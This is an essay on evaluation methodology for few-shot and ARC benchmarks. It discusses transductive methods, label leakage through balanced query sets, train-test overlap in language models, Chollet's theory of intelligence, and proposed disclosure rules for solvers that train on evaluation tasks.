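Sharing between query images first entered few-shot testing through a routine component of neural networks. Batch normalisation rescales each signal inside a network according to its mean μ and standard deviation σ across the images in the current batch:

rescaled signal = (x − μ) / σ

Suppose a photograph of a lion produces a signal of 6. In a batch with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, this is normalized to +0.5, but if the mean were 8, it would be normalized to −1. The prediction for the lion therefore depends partly on the other photographs if the tester puts all the query images through the network together.

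Nichol and colleagues noticed that Finn and colleagues had evaluated MAML in this way. They tested their own method, Reptile, both with the whole query set at once and with one query image at a time alongside the support images.

| Method | One-shot | Five-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Reptile, one query at a time | 47.07% | 62.74% |
| MAML, all queries together | 48.70% | 63.11% |
| Reptile, all queries together | 49.97% | 65.99% |

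These are five-way scores on mini-ImageNet. Reptile is ahead of MAML in the five-shot setting by clearly more than the margins of error. It is slightly behind in the other setting, but that difference is not clearly larger than the margins of error. The gain of about three points came entirely from unlabelled images. *TaskNorm* (2020) later compared several kinds of normalisation and found that MAML was clearly most accurate with the kind that shares information between query images.

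Other researchers designed methods specifically to exploit the query set. According to *Towards Practical Few-Shot Query Sets* (2022), these methods can outperform those that classify one image at a time by as much as 10% on standard benchmarks.

Veilleux and colleagues suspected that some of this advantage came from the way testers built the query sets. A standard set of 75 images has exactly 15 from each class. One method, PT-MAP, assumes equal numbers and forces its predictions to match. If it has already found 15 vases and is unsure about another image, it can rule out "vase". Outside a benchmark, equal numbers aren't guaranteed, and a tester can arrange them only by knowing the labels. The query set therefore leaked information about the labels as a group, though not about any individual label.

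Veilleux and colleagues drew the class proportions at random to remove this help, but kept 75 images in each query set. The table gives one-shot, five-way scores on mini-ImageNet with the smaller of their two main networks. The scores for equal class sizes are calculated by adding the reported drops to the scores for random proportions.

| Method | Uses the whole query set? | Equal classes | Random proportions |
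|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleShot | No | about 63% | 63.0% |
| Entropy-Min | Yes | 63.6% | 58.5% |
| PT-MAP | Yes | 76.9% | 60.1% |
| TIM | Yes | 71.8% | 67.3% |

PT-MAP went from the best of these methods to worse than SimpleShot, which classifies one image at a time. Across the datasets and networks tested, PT-MAP lost more than 18 points on average, Entropy-Min about 7 and TIM about 4. More than half of the transductive methods did worse overall than the inductive baselines.

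Veilleux and colleagues also introduced their own method, which was designed for unequal classes, so the new test suited it. But PT-MAP's losses are too large and consistent for this to matter much. The results don't discredit transduction in general, since TIM still outperformed SimpleShot in the one-shot test.

ARC has no fixed quota of answers for a solver to exploit. The closest parallel is the batch of puzzles, since joint training benefits from having hundreds in the same style at once.

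### Training on unlabelled test images

Some image classifiers also update their weights on test images. Entropy-Min, for example, fine-tunes the network during the test on both the support set and the unlabelled query images. *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2019) proposed it as a simple method for others to beat and advised readers to take results on existing benchmarks "with a grain of salt".

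*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, by Sun and colleagues, applied a similar idea to ordinary image recognition, where the test images come with no labelled examples of their own. The 2019 version addresses test images that differ from the training images, for instance because they are blurred. Before classifying an image, the model trains on an exercise whose answer it can generate from the image itself, such as rotating the image and predicting the angle. This can adapt the model to blur without revealing what the image shows.

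The comparison in that paper was fair because its main baseline learned the same exercise during ordinary training but kept its weights fixed during the test. Any difference in results therefore came from the updates at test time. These helped substantially when the test images differed from the training images and did no harm otherwise.

Adapting to test data also has a drawback. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) discusses a related approach in which developers collect unlabelled data from the test conditions in advance. That makes the problem easier, but the model then works well only under those conditions. HRM is similarly limited, since it can answer only the tasks it has trained on.

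These researchers usually reported results that relied on unlabelled test cases separately, and none proposed banning the practice. Nichol and colleagues added "+ Transduction" to the names of methods that used it, and Veilleux and colleagues put inductive and transductive methods in separate blocks of their tables. This lets readers compare methods that used the same kind of information. ARC's leaderboards don't yet make that easy for solvers that train on evaluation tasks.

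### Why pooling tasks is different

A "transductive" label of this kind wouldn't fully describe HRM or TRM, because they share labelled examples between tasks. The transductive image methods share unlabelled queries within a single task. Veilleux and colleagues specify that each task is independent, so a model carries nothing over from one task to the next.

| What the model learns from | One test task at a time | Many test tasks together |
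|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | MAML; Akyürek and colleagues on ARC | HRM, TRM and both versions of Vakde's transformer |
| Unlabelled test inputs | Transductive image methods; CompressARC | Vakde's first version |

There is a good reason for image researchers to keep tasks separate. The 20 test classes of mini-ImageNet have 600 photographs each, and testers reuse them in thousands of tasks. In a run of 10,000 five-way, one-shot tasks, each class appears in about 2,500 tasks, with one labelled photograph each time. The chance that a particular photograph never serves as a labelled example is

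(1 − 1/600)²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1.5%.

If the support sets' labels named the classes, a model that pooled all the support sets would learn the correct labels of about 98% of the query photographs. This would be answer leakage, even though the model had trained only on support sets.

Pooling ARC tasks doesn't have this effect, because the demonstration pairs of one task don't contain the test output of another, so the image researchers' reason for keeping tasks separate doesn't apply to ARC. Their practice of reporting different conditions separately still applies, because a solver that has learned from 400 evaluation tasks has had help that MAML never gets.

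### Definitions written for language models

People who call HRM contaminated are often thinking of a different kind of benchmark, the language-model test, which usually consists of separate questions, such as mathematics problems, each with a stored answer. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) defines overlap as the extent to which a benchmark's test data appears in a model's training data. It reports that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 programming problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones, although OpenAI had claimed there was no contamination.

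*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes contamination as the use of test data in training, "meaning the model has already seen the correct answer", and extends the idea to models that search the web during a test. On three benchmarks, such models found a published copy of the dataset, with answers, for roughly 3% of the questions. When the researchers blocked the site that hosted the copies, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%.

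For a mathematics problem, it is reasonable to assume that a model trained on the test item has seen the answer, because the item consists of little else. An ARC item also includes a lesson. The toy task's file contains eight grids, six of them in the demonstration pairs. Counting how many of the eight a model trained on gives a misleading picture:

| What the model trained on | Share of the task's grids | Has it seen the answer? |
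|---|---|---|
| Demonstration pairs | 6 of 8, or 75% | No |
| Demonstration pairs and test input | 7 of 8, or 87.5% | No |
| Test output alone | 1 of 8, or 12.5% | Yes |

Only the model with the least overlap was trained on the answer. A developer could accurately report 75% overlap for HRM, but most readers would draw the wrong conclusion from that figure.

The broad definitions of contamination work better for language models that learn from web pages than for solvers whose developers remove the answers before training. A language model that has trained on one of ARC's complete public files has seen the puzzle's answer as well as its worked examples.

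Zhang and colleagues want developers who report results on public tests to publish either their training data or figures for its overlap with the test. Only nine of the 30 language models they examined met this standard. For ARC, a useful disclosure would give separate overlap figures for demonstration pairs, test inputs and test outputs. It would also show whether the model trained on them before or during the test because, as McGovern found, a task is no longer a good measure of adaptation if the model trained on it beforehand.

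## What is the score meant to measure, and does that decide what is allowed?

Unlike the image tests, ARC is based on an explicit theory. Chollet built it to measure intelligence, and his definition of intelligence is directly relevant to whether a solver may train during the test.

### Skill that a developer can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that a machine's skill at a task is poor evidence of its intelligence, because a developer can "buy" skill by writing knowledge of the task into the program, as IBM's engineers did with the chess computer Deep Blue, or by supplying more training data. Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores past situations with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by finding the most similar stored one. With unlimited examples, the table could play any one video game well, but nothing in it would help with a different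 game.

His real example is OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, which trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore wants a test to use tasks that neither the system nor its developer has seen before. He calls the ability to handle them developer-aware generalisation, which in effect counts the developer as part of the system. If a developer solves a puzzle and writes the solution into a program, only the developer has shown intelligence.

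He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Value is the importance the tester gives to the task, and skill is how well the system ends up performing it. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system can't get from its starting knowledge and the simplest program that fits the training examples. Prior knowledge counts against a system twice, since it raises the bottom of the fraction and lowers the top.

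Nobody can apply this formula exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. It also gives some odd results. If "reverse each row" is the shortest program that fits the toy task's demonstration pairs, the same program solves the test, so the task has no generalisation difficulty and would add nothing to any solver's intelligence as the formula defines it.

ARC's official score measures only the skill term in the formula. Chollet tried to hold the other terms steady by giving each task a small, fixed number of examples, assuming only Core Knowledge, and choosing tasks he thought would be hard to generate artificially. Developers have since proved him wrong on the last point, and Li and colleagues used 400,000 synthetic puzzles. A solver's score can now rise because its developer gave it more practice, which can't be detected from the score alone.

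### Where weight updates fit in the theory

Chollet's theory doesn't require a solver to keep its weights fixed. He separates the intelligent system, which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, which performs the task. One of his examples of an intelligent system is an algorithm that creates and trains neural networks to play games, and the trained network, with its weights frozen, is only a skill program.

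Chollet also points out that a real test, such as a child's exam, involves the whole system, which keeps adapting as it works. In his model, this adaptation is further training without feedback on the answers. A solver that trains on test inputs without their outputs does much the same thing.

Joint training is harder to fit into Chollet's model, which assumes for simplicity that a system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge. He says the model could be extended to systems that learn continuously across overlapping tasks, as people do, but he doesn't work out how to count what a system learns from one test task about another.

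The figure of 1,000 training examples also understates HRM and TRM's experience under Chollet's theory. By his definition, repeated information counts as new experience until the learner absorbs it. TRM's original training took more than 700,000 updates, so by this measure it had far more experience than a person who looks at each example once.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Chollet offers his definition of intelligence as a useful one among many. So people can reasonably want to learn other things from an ARC score.

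### Three things a score can describe

A score can describe how a fixed model performs, which is what a company needs to know if it plans to use the model as its developer delivers it. ARC Prize tests commercial models this way on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. It gives the model a task, and the model returns a grid without using tools or updating its weights.

A score can also measure a learning procedure, meaning everything a solver does to get from a few examples to an answer, including any weight updates. ARC Prize's competition ranks solvers this way.

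The score can instead measure how efficiently a procedure learns, meaning how much it achieves with a given amount of data or computing. This is closest to the organisers' stated goal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, their current introduction to the benchmarks, defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans.

Methods can rank in opposite orders on data use and computing time. CompressARC learns from one puzzle at a time, so it uses very little data, but 400 puzzles at 20 minutes each would take about 133 hours on one graphics card. Vakde's second version uses far more data for each answer and finishes the whole set in an hour and a half. Chollet's formula counts only information, though he lists computing, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency that a tester might care about.

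The table judges five practices by whether the resulting score would be a fair description of each of these things.

| Practice | Fixed model | Learning procedure | Learning efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-task training | Misleading: the weights change before the model answers | Fair: the updates are part of the procedure | Fair if the cost includes the updates |
| Joint training | Misleading: the model can answer only tasks it has trained on | Fair for learning from a batch, misleading for learning from one task | Fair if the other tasks count as data |
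| Training on test inputs | Misleading: the model has adapted to the grids that determine its score | Fair for a task's own input; inputs from other tasks make it a batch result | Fair if the inputs count as data |
| Heavy synthetic pretraining | Fair: the model has the skill, however it got it | Doubtful: the model may recognise a rule it has practised instead of working it out | Misleading unless the synthetic data and its cost count |
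| Training on answers to the scored tasks | Misleading: the model may recall the grid | Misleading: recall requires no learning from the examples | Misleading: the answer itself replaces the learning |

Training on the answers is the only practice that is misleading for every purpose in the table. The other four are misleading for some purposes and fair for others, so calling them all contamination hides the differences between them.

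HRM is also a fixed model in the sense that its weights stop changing before it answers, but by then it has trained on the test's tasks. Its score is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on new puzzles without further training.

The table also shows why a ban on weight updates would be a strange way to apply Chollet's theory. The ban would rule out learning during the test, which his theory treats as part of intelligence, but still let developers build up a system's skill beforehand with millions of practice puzzles.

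### The argument over purpose

When critics on Hacker News questioned the small transformer, Vakde replied that they should judge the training algorithm and that the weights are irrelevant. On this view, a language model and the small transformer are both made by choosing data that covers some range of tasks and training a large enough network on it. The language model's developer covers an enormous range and then freezes the weights. Vakde argued that for a narrower range, a small dataset and continued training might achieve the same result.

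Chollet's distinction between the system that learns and the program it produces supports this view, as does the way people take tests. In the comments on the forum post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(*, one commenter called it absurd to demand frozen weights, because nobody anaesthetises people between puzzles to stop them from forming memories. The commenter also thought generating millions of practice examples was arguably cheating.

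The comparison with people supports allowing a model to learn during the test and carry lessons from one puzzle to the next. It gives less support to joint training, in which the model studies the last puzzle hundreds of times before answering the first.

One of Vakde's critics on Hacker News raised a broader objection than the use of evaluation tasks, arguing that the small transformer's high ARC score is weak evidence of general ability. The critic invoked the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI about how a system can tell which of the many things it knows are relevant to its situation. ARC's makers have largely solved that problem for the solver by collecting about a thousand small puzzles in a single format. A model that depends on the size and shape of this collection would struggle in a world where most information is irrelevant. The critic argued that the small transformer would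 fail completely if it had to write code or do research in place of a general assistant such as Claude Opus.

Vakde partly concedes the premise, listing among ARC's attractions that it has very few samples and that its training set contains every concept needed for the evaluation set. The critic is right that the score isn't evidence of general ability, and Vakde doesn't claim that it is. But this has little to do with training on evaluation tasks, since a program that searched a handwritten list of grid operations would be no more useful as an assistant, even if it never trained on anything.

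A better test of Vakde's position would be whether the same procedure can learn very different things. The evidence is mixed. TRM learned to solve both Sudoku and ARC puzzles with much the same method. But Vakde expects ARC-AGI-3 to require significant changes and a much larger model, and acknowledges having no proof yet that the approach extends to broader problems.

Another online commenter, discussing HRM and TRM, argued that the organisers should forbid training on the evaluation tasks if ARC tests whether a model can generalise to them. If the tasks are instead supposed to stay hard even for a model that has trained on their examples, the commenter argued, the results show that ARC is easier than its makers advertised.

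The first half of the dilemma is unconvincing, because a model that trains on the demonstration pairs still has to generalise from them to the test input. The second half is partly convincing. Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, appeared able to tackle ARC. Six years later, a transformer made mostly of standard parts solved 44% of the public tasks for less than a dollar. However, Chollet had already warned that ARC might be open to unintelligent shortcuts, and had planned competitions to find them. The result also applies mainly to ARC-AGI-1, since the same small transformer, jointly trained from scratch, scores 7% on the public tasks of the harder ARC-AGI-2.

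ARC Prize accepts the practice but, in its examination of HRM, offers the hypothesis that HRM's way of learning "will not generalize". It points out that the rule a model learns stays implicit in its weights. A solver that writes programs would express the toy task's rule as a line of code, which a person could inspect or another program could reuse. HRM's version of the rule is hard to separate from everything else in the model.

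ARC Prize did not test the hypothesis, and explicit code can also fail to generalise, as some of Li and colleagues' programs did. Some months later, ARC Prize wrote more favourably of "early success" with training weights directly to represent a program for a task. In any case, its doubt is consistent with its acceptance of the method, because organisers can allow a method in a competition without believing that it will lead to more general AI.

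The dispute over ARC's purpose is older than HRM and doesn't depend on weight updates. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, solved about half of a sample of 100 public evaluation tasks with GPT-4o, without changing the model's weights. For each task, the model wrote about 5,000 Python programs, then about 3,000 revisions of the 12 most promising. Mitchell argued in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that this violated the spirit of ARC because it took so much computation and human work on the prompt, and because it was unclear whether the method did any abstraction.

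Mitchell had similar doubts about MindsAI, whose model did update its weights during the test. She drew a comparison with chess, where computers search huge numbers of moves and good human players consider only a few because they understand the position. She was objecting to inefficiency, and a rule against training on evaluation tasks would not have affected Greenblatt's entry.

### Would new rules help?

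ARC Prize currently allows unlimited pretraining. Vakde has proposed banning all training before submission, so that every solver would start from random weights and do all its learning within the competition's 12 hours. Other machine-learning contests already limit training in similar ways.

The ban would not fulfil Vakde's hope of ending practice on synthetic puzzles, because a developer could include a puzzle generator in the submitted program and run it during the 12 hours. It would also exclude every pretrained language model, as well as TRM unless a faster training method were found. The ban would therefore work better as a rule for a separate contest than for the whole benchmark.

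A second proposal, from Vakde's post on the 44% result, is to disallow synthetic data for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that using synthetic data made sense until 2024, when deep learning scored badly on ARC, but that everyone now knows a network can learn almost anything from enough examples. The organisers would have to decide what counts as synthetic, because rotated puzzles are also generated and Vakde's own model trains on them.

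Enforcement would be harder still, because the organisers can read a competitor's code but can't reliably tell which puzzles a set of pretrained weights was trained on. The two bans would work better together. If all training took place during the run, any puzzle generator would have to be in the submitted code, where the organisers could find it.

Separate charts would be easier to introduce because nobody would have to stop doing anything. Vakde proposes them because a single chart of score against cost per task mixes solvers whose costs aren't comparable. ARC Prize already reports two test setups separately for ARC-AGI-3 because they "answer different evaluation questions".

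The charts would be more informative if they divided solvers by whether their weights change during the test and, if so, whether they learn from one evaluation task or many. Dividing them into language models and small networks would be a mistake, because language models differ on this point. Akyürek and colleagues used one that trained during the test, while Frieder's system appears to have used one with fixed weights.

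The remaining proposal is to present tasks one at a time. A Hacker News commenter predicted that Vakde's model would not reach 44% this way, and the 20% score from separate training supports the prediction. After each task, the solver could either return to its starting weights, as Akyürek and colleagues' does, or keep what it has learned, as a person would.

In the second case, the solver would meet task k after seeing k − 1 others. Over n tasks, the average number of earlier tasks is

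(n − 1)/2,

which for 400 tasks is 199.5, or half of the 399 that joint training provides. The first task would get no help and the last would get as much as in joint training. Scores would depend on the order of the tasks, so the organisers would need to average over several random orders. A solver might also have to train again after each task, at much greater cost. This would still be the most realistic test of a system that learns continuously.

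The organisers would also have to decide whether to tell the solver how it did after each task. A commenter on Hacker News argued that any feedback, even the percentage solved, would amount to training on the test. This is true if the solver can change its earlier answers. If those answers are final, feedback on one task gives it another example to learn from without revealing the answer to the next.

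In 2019 Chollet suggested a more radical change, in which a solver would keep requesting new test inputs for the same task, answering them and receiving feedback until it could solve any input reliably. Its score would depend on how much feedback it needed. On the toy task, a solver that mirrored every grid correctly after one correction would beat one that needed ten. This would measure learning directly, but each task would need a program to generate new inputs and their correct outputs. An ordinary ARC task has only a few handmade pairs.

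### What a report should disclose

Developers can describe their solvers properly without a rule change. ARC Prize asks people who publish unverified scores to state which data they tested on and how they ran the test. It doesn't ask what the solver trained on, which is what readers of the HRM paper most needed to know. Six items would cover the main disputes, and the right-hand column lists the answers for Vakde's second version.

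| What to disclose | Example: Vakde's second version |
|---|---|
| Which evaluation tasks, and which parts of them, the solver trained on, and when | Demonstration pairs of the 400 public evaluation tasks, in the training run that produced the score |
| Joint or separate training | Joint, together with the training set |
| Use of test inputs | Read only when answering |
| Other ARC data, including synthetic puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 training set; other sources unclear |
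| Which set determined the score | Public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 |
| Total cost | $0.67 for training and for answering all 400 tasks |

Vakde's project is unusually open, but it doesn't make clear whether the 44% run used ARC-AGI-2 or ConceptARC. A list of changes to the code names both among the data sources the project supports or uses. The omission matters because ARC-AGI-2 shares some tasks with the first version of ARC. Vakde has warned others against mixing the two versions, so the run probably left the overlapping tasks out.

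Cost belongs on the list because a score alone doesn't measure efficiency. When comparing commercial reasoning models, ARC Prize wrote, "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science." The total is easy to calculate for a solver trained from scratch, but developers of large language models rarely publish what pretraining cost. A report that can't include that figure should at least state that its total excludes pretraining.
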